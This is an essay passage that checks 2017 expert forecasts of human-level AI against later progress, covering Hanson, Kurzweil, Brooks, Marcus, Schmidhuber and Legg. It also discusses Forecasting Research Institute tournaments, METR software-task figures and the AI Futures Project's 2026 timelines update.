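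Hanson's answer follows from his view that copying a brain is easier than designing a mind. His forecast that emulation will arrive within about a century can't fail until about 2117. His forecast that other approaches will need two to four centuries would fail much sooner if a learned system reached human level in the next few decades, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts think something even more demanding will probably happen this century. Progress since 2017 has already made two to four centuries look very long, but it hasn't strictly refuted him, because it has been rapid on many tasks without yet covering the full range.

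Kurzweil's forecast has three years left to come true. It covers every area in which people were still superior in 2017, so machines that excelled at mathematics but could not learn a job would not satisfy it. Brooks made his own forecast much harder to test by replacing "as capable as the brain" with "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". A machine that could do every job would not refute him unless people also accepted that it was conscious.

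Marcus's answer is hard to score. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games without instructions, which is some evidence that machines can reason about new situations well before 2037. He could reply that they don't yet do so as fluently or reliably as people. He also told the magazine that then-current techniques weren't strong enough for hard problems in language and common sense. Whether he was right depends on whether transformers count as then-current, since the transformer paper appeared that same month, June 2017.

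Jürgen Schmidhuber, who leads a Swiss AI laboratory, came closest in that feature to saying that known algorithms are enough. He said researchers already knew how to give machines curiosity and creativity, and that "this will scale." When asked for a date, he answered "Soon," which can't be proven wrong because he gave no year or test.

Legg's forecast has changed little since 2009, when the mean of his estimate was 2028. He now gives minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by that year. This consistency is more impressive than a forecast that changes with every new model, but it is not evidence that the date is right. He could also be right about the year but wrong about the methods, since he had expected deep belief networks to fill the gap.

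Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, and several by experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists in the field gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

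The institute's 2026 panel had a similar experience within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the expected increase had already happened.

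These are two striking results out of hundreds of questions, and they come from mathematics and software, where AI has improved fastest. They don't show that the same experts underestimate AI progress equally for whole occupations, which also require reliability and learning on the job.

People close to the AI companies, by contrast, have tended to predict AGI too early. In March 2025, Fortune quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". He said only that this was possible, so he wasn't strictly wrong, but by late 2026 no system was generally agreed to be AGI. Fortune noted that such predictions also help to justify the enormous sums that companies are spending on computers.

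In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has gone at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. It also admits that its prediction of a large, centralised Chinese AI effort by mid-2026 seems not to have come true. At 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028, so this forecast could be tested much earlier than Hanson's or Brooks's.
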